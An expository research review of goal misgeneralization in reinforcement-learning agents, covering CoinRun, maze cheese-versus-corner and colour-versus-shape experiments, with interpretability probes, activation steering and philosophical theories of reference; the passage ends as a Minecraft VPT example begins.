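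Besides coins, it responded strongly to a white square in the top left corner of the image, where the game displays the agent's speed. White meant that the agent was running right at full speed. At one point, the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin. Training would hardly have discouraged this mistake, because every real coin lay at the end of a level.

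To check that their features did what they seemed to do, the researchers edited the network. If **v** is the direction in activation space that corresponds to a feature, the matrix

P = I − **vv**ᵀ / ‖**v**‖²

removes that direction from any set of activations and leaves the rest unchanged. They built P into the weights of the following layer, which blinded the network to one feature at a time. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause:

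| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is good evidence about the role factor for obstacles. Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws and changed little else. The removal did not completely blind the agent to buzzsaws, because the original network died on them in 32.2% of levels when the researchers made them invisible on the screen. The network must have had other ways to detect them.

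The two edits did not change the coin feature, so they do not show that the agent used it to choose its moves. Editing the coin feature on ordinary levels might not have shown much either, because an agent that couldn't detect coins could still have reached them by running right.

The researchers who moved the coin later ran this network on their altered levels, and it ignored the coin just as their own agents did. So an agent can have a feature that responds to coins and raises the critic's estimate, and still run past them. In this network, the critic's estimate and the probabilities of the nine possible moves are all computed from the same final hidden layer. Any information about coins that affects the estimate must therefore reach that layer, but it apparently has little effect on which move the agent makes.

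The attribution is also hard to interpret, because a coin and a long wall appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Either way, its estimates on training levels would be the same, but an engineer would attribute different importance to the coin.

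When the second group repeated the attribution analysis on levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer received positive credit. Instead of one clear coin feature, they found several that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and they called these results somewhat inconclusive. The main contributor to the original analysis agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out several confounds in the new experiment:

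- The network had trained on the original game, while the altered levels came from a later version without the speed display, so the images differed in more than the coin's position.
- The group had used the altered levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their credit. The old coin feature might still have received some credit, but too little to be selected.
- A drop in credit could mean that the coin feature was less active on the new images, or that the critic's estimate depended on it less when it was active.
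- The pictures used to label a feature are the ones that activate it most strongly, so coins can dominate them even if the feature gives coins only a small weight.

The third point is directly relevant to the agent's goal. The experiment could not distinguish between two explanations. If the feature was less active, the network may have failed to recognise a coin away from its wall. If it was active but had less effect, the network may have recognised the coin and attached little value to it there.

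### Looking for the coin in the agent's internal state

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) drew a stronger conclusion about their own CoinRun agent. They write that their investigation "suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all". They reached this conclusion indirectly, while studying whether an agent could avoid misgeneralization by asking for help.

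They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. On the random levels, the first agent could hand control to the expert for a step. In the first version, it did so whenever it was unsure which move to make, for instance when no move had a high probability. It handed over control most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of the level.

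Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have realised at the wall that there was no coin. If so, this would support the hypothesis that it wanted the coin but was wrong about its location. A simpler explanation is that the agent's uncertainty may only reflect that training hadn't taught it what to do there. Each training level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it had hardly any experience of standing at the wall with no coin.

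Turning back at the end would have been better evidence, but many of these networks are poorly equipped to do it. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory and saw one image at a time. Such an agent might turn left at a wall with no coin, but once the wall was off the screen, the agent would have no record of reaching it and might well turn right again. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained had memory, so this would be a fairer test of them.

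To find out how well any method of asking for help could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on the levels with moved coins. At every step, a helper chose whether the first agent or the expert should act. One helper received the raw screen image, and the other received the activations of the first agent's penultimate layer. If those activations carried the coin's position in a usable form, the second helper could have learned to call the expert when a coin appeared.

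Both helpers performed very well, but they seemed to use different strategies:

| Helper's input | Calls for help with the coin present | Calls for help with the coin absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| raw screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| first agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the raw image called the expert when there was a coin to collect. The helper with the agent's activations tended to call the expert near ledges, wherever the coin was. Coins often lay on ledges in these levels, so this was a good strategy for a helper that could not detect coins.

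The result is suggestive, but weaker evidence than a failed probe would be. A probe is trained to recover the coin's position from the activations as well as possible, whereas a helper is trained only to earn reward and may rely on ledges even if coin information is available. The second helper's calls also varied with the coin's presence, though in the opposite direction from what one would expect if it were looking for coins. Differences in the scenery could explain this. The test covers only one layer of one network, and an earlier layer might detect coins even if later layers discard the information.

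The coin feature in the older network came from a middle layer of a different agent, so the finding does not conflict with it. The finding is also compatible with Ravichander and colleagues' result that networks can keep information their task does not require, because that result does not imply that every network must.

Trinh and colleagues explain the missing coin by saying that PPO fails to capture things that are not immediately relevant to reward. The coin was the only source of reward, but in the training levels the agent did not need to see the coin to reach it. It needed to see the next pit or enemy to choose its moves.

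### Whether the agent intended to get the coin

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that researchers can apply to behaviour, and uses the CoinRun agents as a test case. On the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if, were another action guaranteed to cause the same outcome, that other action would be just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

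This version refers to what is good for the agent, which an observer may not know. The behavioural version refers instead to a change in what the agent does. Let Γ(M) be the policy an agent adopts in environment M, and let M′ be the same environment with some outcome guaranteed. If Γ(M′) differs from Γ(M), the outcome was part of the agent's reason for acting. The full definition also requires the set of guaranteed outcomes to be minimal, so that side effects do not count as intended merely because the set also contains an intended outcome.

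Ward and colleagues treat a coin placed directly in front of the agent as a guarantee that it can have the coin. The default agent still runs to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained on varied coin positions goes for the coin instead of running to the end, so it did intend to get it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check every minimal set of outcomes in practice, so they claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for the default agent to run to the end.

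Their verdict on the default agent also depends on an assumption about what the agent can detect. They prove that the behavioural definition agrees with one based on the agent's own beliefs and utility if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and changes policy only for a strict gain. They also assume that the observer and the agent share a model of the environment. If the agent can't detect a coin in the middle of a level, it can't take into account what the observer has guaranteed. Similarly, Bob would still go ahead with the fire if the insurance company had already paid him but he hadn't heard about it.

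An agent that wanted the coin but could not recognise it away from the wall would also fail the test. So Trinh and colleagues' finding, if it is correct, makes the agent's unchanged behaviour weaker evidence of what it intends. The finding also supports the same conclusion about its intention more directly, because an agent with no representation of the coin has no internal state through which the coin could guide its actions.

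The same reasoning can be applied to the wall, although Ward and colleagues do not do this. When the end wall was permeable, the agent reached it and kept moving right. If reaching the wall had been its reason for moving right, one would expect it to stop there. Unlike the coin in the middle, the wall was in its familiar place, and the critic's estimate responded to it.

### Right, end of the level or wall

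If the default agent has no representation of the coin, this excludes the coin as its goal, at least on any view that requires a goal state about coins to respond to coins. It does not tell us which of the remaining goals the agent has, since none of them requires it to detect a coin. Descriptions of the result differ on this point. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent learned to move right, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the learned goal as "go to the end of the level". The candidates make different predictions for the actor:

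| Candidate goal | Coin in the middle | Permeable end wall | No representation of the coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the coin | goes to the coin | depends on where the coin is | ruled out |
| the end wall | runs past the coin | stops at the wall or returns to it | allowed |
| the end of the level | runs past the coin | continues if the level extends beyond the wall | allowed |
| moving right | runs past the coin | continues | allowed |

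The permeable wall test is strong evidence against the end wall being the agent's goal, because the agent carried on through the wall in all 114 cases. The test may not be quite decisive, since training had never shaped what the agent did after reaching the wall. An agent whose goal was to touch the wall might have done so and then kept moving right out of habit.

The test does not separate the last two candidates, seeking the end of the level and moving right. Once the agent can walk through the wall, the level arguably ends further to the right, so an agent seeking the end would also keep going. A level that doubled back, with its end to the left of its middle, would separate them. An agent seeking the end would have to turn round, while an agent that simply moves right would get stuck at the bend.

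The two candidate goals, reaching the end of the level and moving right, also differ in what would satisfy them. An agent that seeks the end of the level can reach it, but there is always somewhere further right to go, so it is hard to name an outcome that would satisfy the goal of moving right. A fixed habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same runs without any goal state that could refer to the coin, the wall or the end of the level.

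## The maze agent that chooses between cheese and corner

The default CoinRun agents mostly ignored the coin, and one group found no sign that the network it studied registered the coin. A maze agent from Langosco and colleagues is a less clear case because it goes to its target in some mazes and ignores it in others, even though its network has internal activity that tracks the target's location.

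The agent, shown as a mouse, starts in the bottom left corner of a maze and has to reach a piece of cheese, which brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Its input is a small image of the whole maze, so the cheese is always visible, unlike the coin, which was often out of sight. The network has no memory. It has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and about 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

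The researchers trained fifteen networks of this kind, each on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps. For the first network, the cheese was always in the top right corner square. For the others, it was somewhere in a region at the top right, which ranged from 2×2 to 15×15 squares depending on the network. When the researchers later put the cheese anywhere in the maze, the first network ignored it and went to the corner, much as the CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level. Networks with larger training regions found the cheese more often, but its position still affected how often they found it until the region was quite large.

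Most of the later research concerns the network trained on the 5×5 region. This network learned to favour the corner, even though the cheese in its training mazes was usually near the corner rather than in it. An agent that went to the corner and stayed there would have missed most of the reward, so the training record counts against the corner as a goal. In CoinRun, by contrast, the training record was fully consistent with the right-hand end of the level as the goal.

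### Predicting the choice

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, investigated whether features of the maze determine which way the mouse goes. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same and split at what the researchers call a *decision square*. In other mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse doesn't have to choose between them.

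They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in the 5×5 training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time.

To improve on this, the researchers used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a maze and converts the total into a probability:

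P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = b₀ + b₁ *d*(cheese, corner) + b₂ *s*(decision square, cheese) + b₃ *d*(decision square, cheese)

Here *d* is the straight-line distance and *s* is the number of steps along the maze's corridors. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ all came out negative, which means that the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. On mazes that the researchers had held back from the fitting, the three features together predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

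| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| none (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| all three | 82.4% |
| without the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| without the steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier forum post by the same team, gives an example. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

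The effect of straight-line distance is stranger. Training discounts a reward by the number of steps it takes to reach it, so straight-line distance should not affect an agent that had learned to maximise discounted reward. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence is fairly weak. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886), and leaving straight-line distance out of the regression lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When the researchers fitted the same regression to thirteen of the networks, the weight on straight-line distance was zero for three of them and slightly positive for another. They are more confident about the effect of the number of steps, because they could test it directly. Lengthening the route to the cheese while keeping the relevant straight-line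 distances the same made the agent far less likely to go to the cheese.

Such regularities may not exist in every agent with mixed goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues (2023) found that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the agents' choices among these goals were often inexplicable.

The regression shows that the maze agent's choice depends partly on the layout, but it does not explain why the agent neglects cheese that is far from the corner. The network might fail to detect the cheese there, or it might detect it and send the agent to the corner anyway. The researchers had to examine the network's internals to distinguish these explanations.

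### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called *channels*. Each grid roughly preserves the layout of the maze, so an activation at the top left of a channel mostly reflects what is at the top left of the image. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels with positive values around the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. Channel 55 was one of the clearest. Setting all its values to zero made the mouse seek cheese slightly but reliably less, without other visible effects on its behaviour.

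The researchers then patched the eleven channels with activations from other mazes to find out what information they carry. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, a patch from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, even if the walls differ. A patch from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other location.

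Across 200 mazes, patching the channels from a maze with the cheese in a different location changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same location. The channels' influence on the mouse therefore depends largely on where the cheese is, but the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

A second measurement gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square, and repeated the experiment with eleven randomly chosen channels:

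| Patched channels | Same cheese location | Random cheese location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels have more effect when the cheese's location changes, as the hypothesis predicts. But patching them from a maze with the same location still changes behaviour more than patching random channels does, which is some evidence against the claim that they carry only the location. The researchers suggest they may have selected channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. They also point out that an average over the whole maze can hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

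### Moving the target by hand

If the mouse goes where channel 55 marks the cheese, writing a different location into the channel should redirect it. The researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 and let the network compute the move as usual. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they calculated a *normalised path probability* for each square. If the direct route to the square takes *t* steps, and the policy π gives the correct move *aᵢ* at square *sᵢ* the probability π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*), then

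P_path = [π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × ... × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁)]^(1/*t*)

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, so a route does not score lower just for being long. The researchers removed the cheese from 13×13 mazes and targeted every open square in turn. Editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647, and a weaker edit to all eleven channels gave 0.695. This difference compounds over a route. An agent that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a mistake about 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for 0.695.

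Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of registering the cheese that the researchers did not find.

Targets far from the route between the start and the top right corner were harder to reach, just as the mouse was less likely to go to real cheese far from the corner. When the researchers wrote a distant location into channel 55, the channel marked it even if the network would not have registered cheese there by itself, and the mouse still often ignored it. This adds to the regression by showing that the mouse is unlikely to ignore distant cheese just because these channels fail to mark it. The unidentified mechanisms could still be part of the explanation, because they may register distant cheese less well.

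Eleven channels track the cheese's actual location, which also makes it harder to argue that the maze agent's goal is the cheese but its estimate of the cheese's location is out of date. Some other part of the network might still represent the corner as the likely location, however.

### Adding and subtracting vectors

Mini and colleagues also steered the agent with two vectors that they computed from pairs of images. For the *cheese vector*, they ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start both times, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then added a multiple of this vector at every step of a run:

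*A*′ = *A* + α (*A*_cheese − *A*_no cheese)

Here *A* is the layer's normal activations and *A*′ the edited ones. With α = −1, the edit at the starting square exactly reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese. The edit is tested at other squares, where the normal activations are different but the researchers still subtract the same vector.

For the *top-right vector*, they compared the original maze with a version in which they had opened a path to a higher square at the top right. They left the cheese where it was. The two vectors had opposite patterns of success:

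| Vector | Added (α = +1) | Subtracted (α = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cheese vector | no effect on cheese-seeking | much less cheese-seeking |
| top-right vector | more likely to go to the corner | no less likely to go to the corner |

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular place. Adding the vector would then have no effect, because the network already detects the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, which supports this explanation. In many mazes, subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, but in a few it does not, so the explanation is incomplete.

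In a follow-up post on the top-right vector, Turner writes that he does not know why subtracting it fails. How the researchers computed the two vectors suggests an explanation. The cheese vector reflects something present in the maze, which subtraction can remove, but the top-right vector reflects a path that the original maze does not have. Adding the top-right vector could make the network respond as if the path were there, but there would be nothing for subtraction to remove. If this explanation is correct, subtraction should work in a maze where the path is already open. It would also mean that both vectors change how the network represents the maze, without directly changing how strongly the agent prefers one destination to another.

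Mini and colleagues favour a different explanation of the top-right vector, that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and the vector raises that priority. The vector often works in mazes with different walls, which supports their explanation. But in one transfer between mazes, Turner found that the mouse tended to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner.

When the researchers made both edits at once, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and was more strongly drawn to the corner. This suggests that the influences of cheese and corner are at least partly separate at this layer.

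### Belief or motivation

In the comments on the forum post, a reader asked why the researchers treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief rather than the motivation.

The experiments so far give little reason to reject this objection. As in the coin example, a wrong estimate of the target's location can redirect an agent without changing its goal. Patching the eleven channels, editing channel 55 and subtracting the cheese vector could all work this way.

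The researchers replied that they used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the whole part of the computation that draws the agent to some place in the maze, which is the cheese's location when there is cheese. On this definition, changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is one way to change its motivation. They added that any motivation must consist of simpler operations that are not motivations themselves, so it is not surprising if a single channel seems only to encode a location.

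Their other reply was that different channels seem to start different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

The first reply is reasonable as a description of the whole circuit, but it largely concedes the point about channel 55. An estimate of the cheese's location can help determine which way the mouse turns without making cheese the mouse's goal. The second reply is better evidence for a link to motivation, because one might expect the rest of the network to use all parts of a simple map in the same way. But an estimate of location could be spread over several channels that cover different areas, and the researchers had not yet worked out how the later layers use channel 42.

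The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent with complicated plans. The researchers replied that they were mainly interested in how learned motivations are structured and did not expect this kind of retargeting to be practical for such agents.

To separate belief from motivation, an engineer could look for an edit that stops the mouse from seeking cheese anywhere in the maze while channel 55 continues to mark the cheese's location. The cheese vector does not do this, since it works only for cheese near a particular place. She would probably have to look in later layers, and another reader of the forum post suggested how to find the right ones. Subtracting the cheese from the input image erases it, and subtracting the cheese vector should have a similar effect in any layer that is still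 decoding the image. The layer where subtraction stops having this effect may be where the network starts to plan its moves.

Finding such an edit would not be enough, because the engineer might only have cut the connection between channel 55 and the choice of moves. That would stop the mouse from seeking cheese whether the channel encoded a belief or a motivation. She also needs a case in which the same information about location serves a different goal. For example, she could keep the first half of the network fixed and train the later layers on two kinds of maze, one where cheese brings a reward and one with differently coloured walls where it brings a penalty. She would then write a false location into channel 55 in both. If the mouse went towards that location in the first kind of maze and avoided it in the second, the channel would be working as an estimate of where the cheese is, and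 something later in the network would determine whether the mouse approaches or avoids it.

Even this result would be about the retrained agent. The original network may use the cheese's location only to go to the cheese. In that case, channel 55 might function partly as a belief and partly as a motivation, and there might be no fact about which one it is.

### Two goals, one goal or none

The influences of cheese and corner seem to have merged by the last convolutional layer. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a later study of the same network, identifies channels in that layer that push the mouse in particular directions. When channel 73 is highly active, for instance, the mouse nearly always goes right. At decision squares in mazes like those in training, this move almost always takes the mouse towards the cheese. In mazes with the cheese outside the 5×5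 region, it took the mouse towards the cheese in 33% of cases and towards the corner in 65%.

Channel 121 does the same for going up. When the experimenter set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This shows that the channel affects the mouse's route, but not that the edit removed a goal of reaching the top right corner. The mouse rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right corner, so any edit that discouraged going up might have helped.

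The study hypothesizes that many components each push the agent towards either the cheese or the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. Its author accepted a reader's suggestion that this fits *shard theory*, on which an agent has several motivational circuits that become active in different situations and together determine what it does. Mini and colleagues similarly describe the network as having multiple goals that depend on context. On this view the agent has at least two goals, one satisfied by reaching the cheese and the other by reaching the corner.

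The agent could instead have a single disjunctive goal, to reach the cheese or the corner. Since either would satisfy it, the mouse should go to whichever is easier to reach, and so choose the cheese more often when the corner is farther from the decision square. But the distance from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted the outcome no better than always guessing "cheese". It had the expected effect in the forum post's regression when combined with other features, but the researchers later concluded that this was probably a statistical artefact. A disjunctive goal also does not obviously explain why the distance between the cheese and the corner is the best predictor. One could add conditions to the goal until it fitted the mouse's behaviour, such as "the cheese if it is close enough to the corner, and otherwise the corner", but with enough conditions the goal would only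 restate that behaviour.

The last possibility is that the agent has no goal state and has learned only habits of movement. For the cheese, the retargeting results count against this. Changing one activation can send the mouse along a different route to a different place, which would not happen if the mouse were following a fixed habit such as going up and right. The network contains a state that specifies a destination, and later layers use it to find a way there. This is better evidence of an internal role than anyone had for the coin, whether channel 55 is the goal or only supplies its location.

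The evidence for a goal of reaching the corner is weaker. The researchers found no channel that marks the corner as the eleven channels mark the cheese, and they made the top-right vector by changing the walls. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither target and settles in a dead end short of the corner. It is also unclear which corner the goal would be about, since the top right square of a small maze is not the top right square of the whole grid. The mouse is more strongly attracted when these two squares are closer together. A general tendency to go up and right would explain much of this without a goal state about the corner. So the circuit evidence supports one goal-directed mechanism for cheese and a second tendency of uncertain kind, rather than the two matching goals that the behaviour suggests.

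It is unclear from the training record what this second tendency refers to. Only the cheese brought a reward, and going to the top right was useful because the cheese was nearby. According to a guess in the later study, the network first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn to go to the cheese, but training stopped before the old tendency had disappeared. If a state is about whatever brought the reward that shaped it, even the tendency to go to the corner might be about cheese. If a state is about the place it leads to, this tendency is about the corner or the region around it.

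Watching whether the mouse turns back at the corner would not settle this either. Like the CoinRun agents without memory, it would return to the decision square with no record of its visit to the corner, so the network would favour the same route again.

The reference of the cheese-seeking mechanism is also uncertain. The experiments varied the cheese's position but not its appearance, so they cannot show whether the eleven channels respond to cheese in particular or to any small yellow object in the maze.

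## The maze agent trained on a yellow line and tested on a yellow gem

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line. They put the line in a random place in each training maze, so that no part of the maze was a better place to go than any other. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the line. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also in random places, so the agent had to choose between an object with the colour of its old target and one with the shape.

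The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

Langosco and colleagues write that this is goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. There was little doubt about what the designers wanted in the coin experiment, but the maze agent's training record fits "reach yellow things", "reach diagonal lines" and "reach yellow diagonal lines" equally well. An engineer who had not decided which of these she wanted could not say whether the agent had gone wrong.

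### What the agents could see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to reproduce the result with the original code and noticed a flaw in the test. The program shrinks each image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent receives it. In large mazes, this leaves an object only a few pixels wide or removes it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

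They call the original result relatively weak for this reason, but a rough calculation suggests that it holds. Suppose the agent always goes to the object it can see when only one is visible, and is equally likely to end up at either when it can see neither. An agent with no preference would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. An agent that always chose the gem when both were visible would reach it first about 85% to 90% of the time, depending on how often both are out of view at once. The observed 89% is close to what a strong preference for the gem would produce.

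To find out where the preference came from, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler environment. The mazes were always 5×5 with no dead ends, and the objects had pure colours and stayed visible. Training took 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test each one on 1,000 levels per experiment. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted a score of 80% as a full preference.

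In the first experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line, while others still went to the gem.

The explanation they propose depends on how a computer stores colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using the red numbers alone or the green numbers alone. On a black background, the two channels contain the following:

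| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yellow line | a line | a line |
| yellow gem | a gem | a gem |
| red line | a line | nothing |
| green line | nothing | a line |

An agent that had learned to use only the green channel could not detect the red line. It would go to the gem because that was the only object it could detect, so we could not infer from the result whether its goal depended more on colour or shape. Given a green line and a yellow gem, the same agent would detect both, and the line would look the same to it as the yellow line had in training.

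Further results support this explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that red and green lines had given different results because the background textures were not evenly coloured. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two colours became much more alike. Given a red line and a green line, about as many of these agents preferred red as preferred green, and many had no strong preference, perhaps because they used both channels.

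If the choice of channel explains the choice of gem, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), less than the researchers expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as colour.

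In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where the line appears only in the red channel, and expected no misgeneralization. When they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half went to each, and the researchers could not explain why. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in the red channel, so an agent that used only that channel and responded to shape should have chosen the line. The unfamiliar green signal may have caused some agents to avoid it. In related tests, the researchers saw signs that agents trained on red lines avoided green and blue ones, possibly because the agents treated those lines as walls.

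### The same training, different targets

The 100 agents in each experiment differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the sequence of mazes it trains on. All of them received rewards only for reaching the same kind of line, yet on the tests some went to the gem and others to the green line. An engineer could not have predicted from the reward or the training procedure which kind of agent she would get.

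Ramanauskas and Şimşek found rarer differences when they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels. Only one agent navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An engineer who trained a hundred agents would probably not have found one like it.

The original researchers had also trained agents with several seeds, and these agents consistently chose the gem over the red line. The difference between the channels appeared only when someone tried a green line. Agents that agree on one cue-conflict test can still disagree on the next, and a result about one trained network may not hold for a network retrained in the same way.

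Whether these differences mean that the agents have different goals depends on the theory of reference. If a goal state is about whatever brought the reward that shaped it, all 100 agents trained on the yellow line have a goal about yellow lines, and those that go to gems are making a different mistake from those that go to green lines. If a goal state is about whatever the agent's behaviour follows, the agents have different goals and need not be making any mistake. On either view their role factors differ, because the same screen leads them to different moves.

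### A mistake about gems or a goal about yellow things

If both a yellow line and a yellow gem activate a maze agent's goal state, we could say that the agent mistook the gem for a line, or that its goal was always to reach yellow things and it has reached one. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the *disjunction problem*.

Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984) gave the best-known form of this problem, which affects theories on which a mental symbol is about the things that cause it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, dogs cause a certain symbol in someone's mind, and one day a fox in poor light causes it too. We want to say that she mistook the fox for a dog, which requires the symbol to mean *dog*. But foxes also cause the symbol, so on these theories it could mean *dog or fox*, in which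 case she made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to anything else that causes the symbol.

Arguably, philosophers added the reference factor largely to allow for mistakes, although they usually cite Twin Earth and the morning star. If a symbol's meaning were only its role, and every application of the symbol were part of that role, no application could be wrong. A separate reference factor supplies a standard for correct application. If a thinker's internal workings lead her to apply a symbol to a fox, but the symbol refers only to dogs, she is mistaken.

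One objection is that calling the result a mistake when role and reference conflict assumes that reference takes precedence. The role could take precedence instead, in which case the symbol meant *dog or fox*. Block's view that role and surroundings together determine the referent does not settle this, because it still requires a reason why the surroundings should pick out only dogs or, for the maze agent, only lines.

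Only yellow lines were present when the agent learned, but that may not be enough to make its goal refer to yellow lines alone. Fodor's example is a person who learns a symbol from seeing dogs. A fox would also have triggered the symbol if one had turned up during the learning period, so the person might equally have learned *dog or fox*. Similarly, a gem in a training maze would presumably have attracted the agent. One could reply that the gem would not have brought a reward, but no gem ever appeared, and whether one would have been rewarded depends on what the designers wanted. Causal theories are supposed to explain content without relying on a teacher's intentions.

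On another proposal, a state refers only to what triggers it under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes the fox in the fog, and it would exclude an agent's errors in mazes where shrinking the image had blurred the objects, but it does not exclude the gem in the simplified mazes, which the agent saw as clearly as it saw anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who confuses foxes with dogs even in good conditions may have a symbol only for the dog family in general. By the same reasoning, if an agent treated gems and lines alike in clear view, its goal would refer to something broader than lines.

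Fodor's own later solution was that some causes depend on others. Shrews cause my *mouse* symbol only because mice do and shrews look like mice. Mice would still cause it even if I learned to recognise shrews, so the symbol means *mouse*. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins objects that this asymmetry appears only if we break a different causal link for each animal. If mouse-like looks stopped causing the symbol, neither animal would cause it. If only one of the animals stopped looking mouse-like, the other would still cause it.

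The objection applies easily to an agent that uses the green channel. Yellow lines and yellow gems both produce high green values, and these activate the state. If we recolour either the lines or the gems, the other still activates the state, so Fodor's test gives no reason to prefer lines to gems.

Another option is teleological theories, which explain what a state refers to by what it has the function of responding to. Altschul (2015) considers the disjunction problem a serious shortcoming of both teleological and causal theories, and it has no agreed solution.

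### The villager under the leaves

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in a much larger agent. VPT, short for Video PreTraining, plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials from a world made of blocks. Its developers first trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe. It nearly always begins by walking to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

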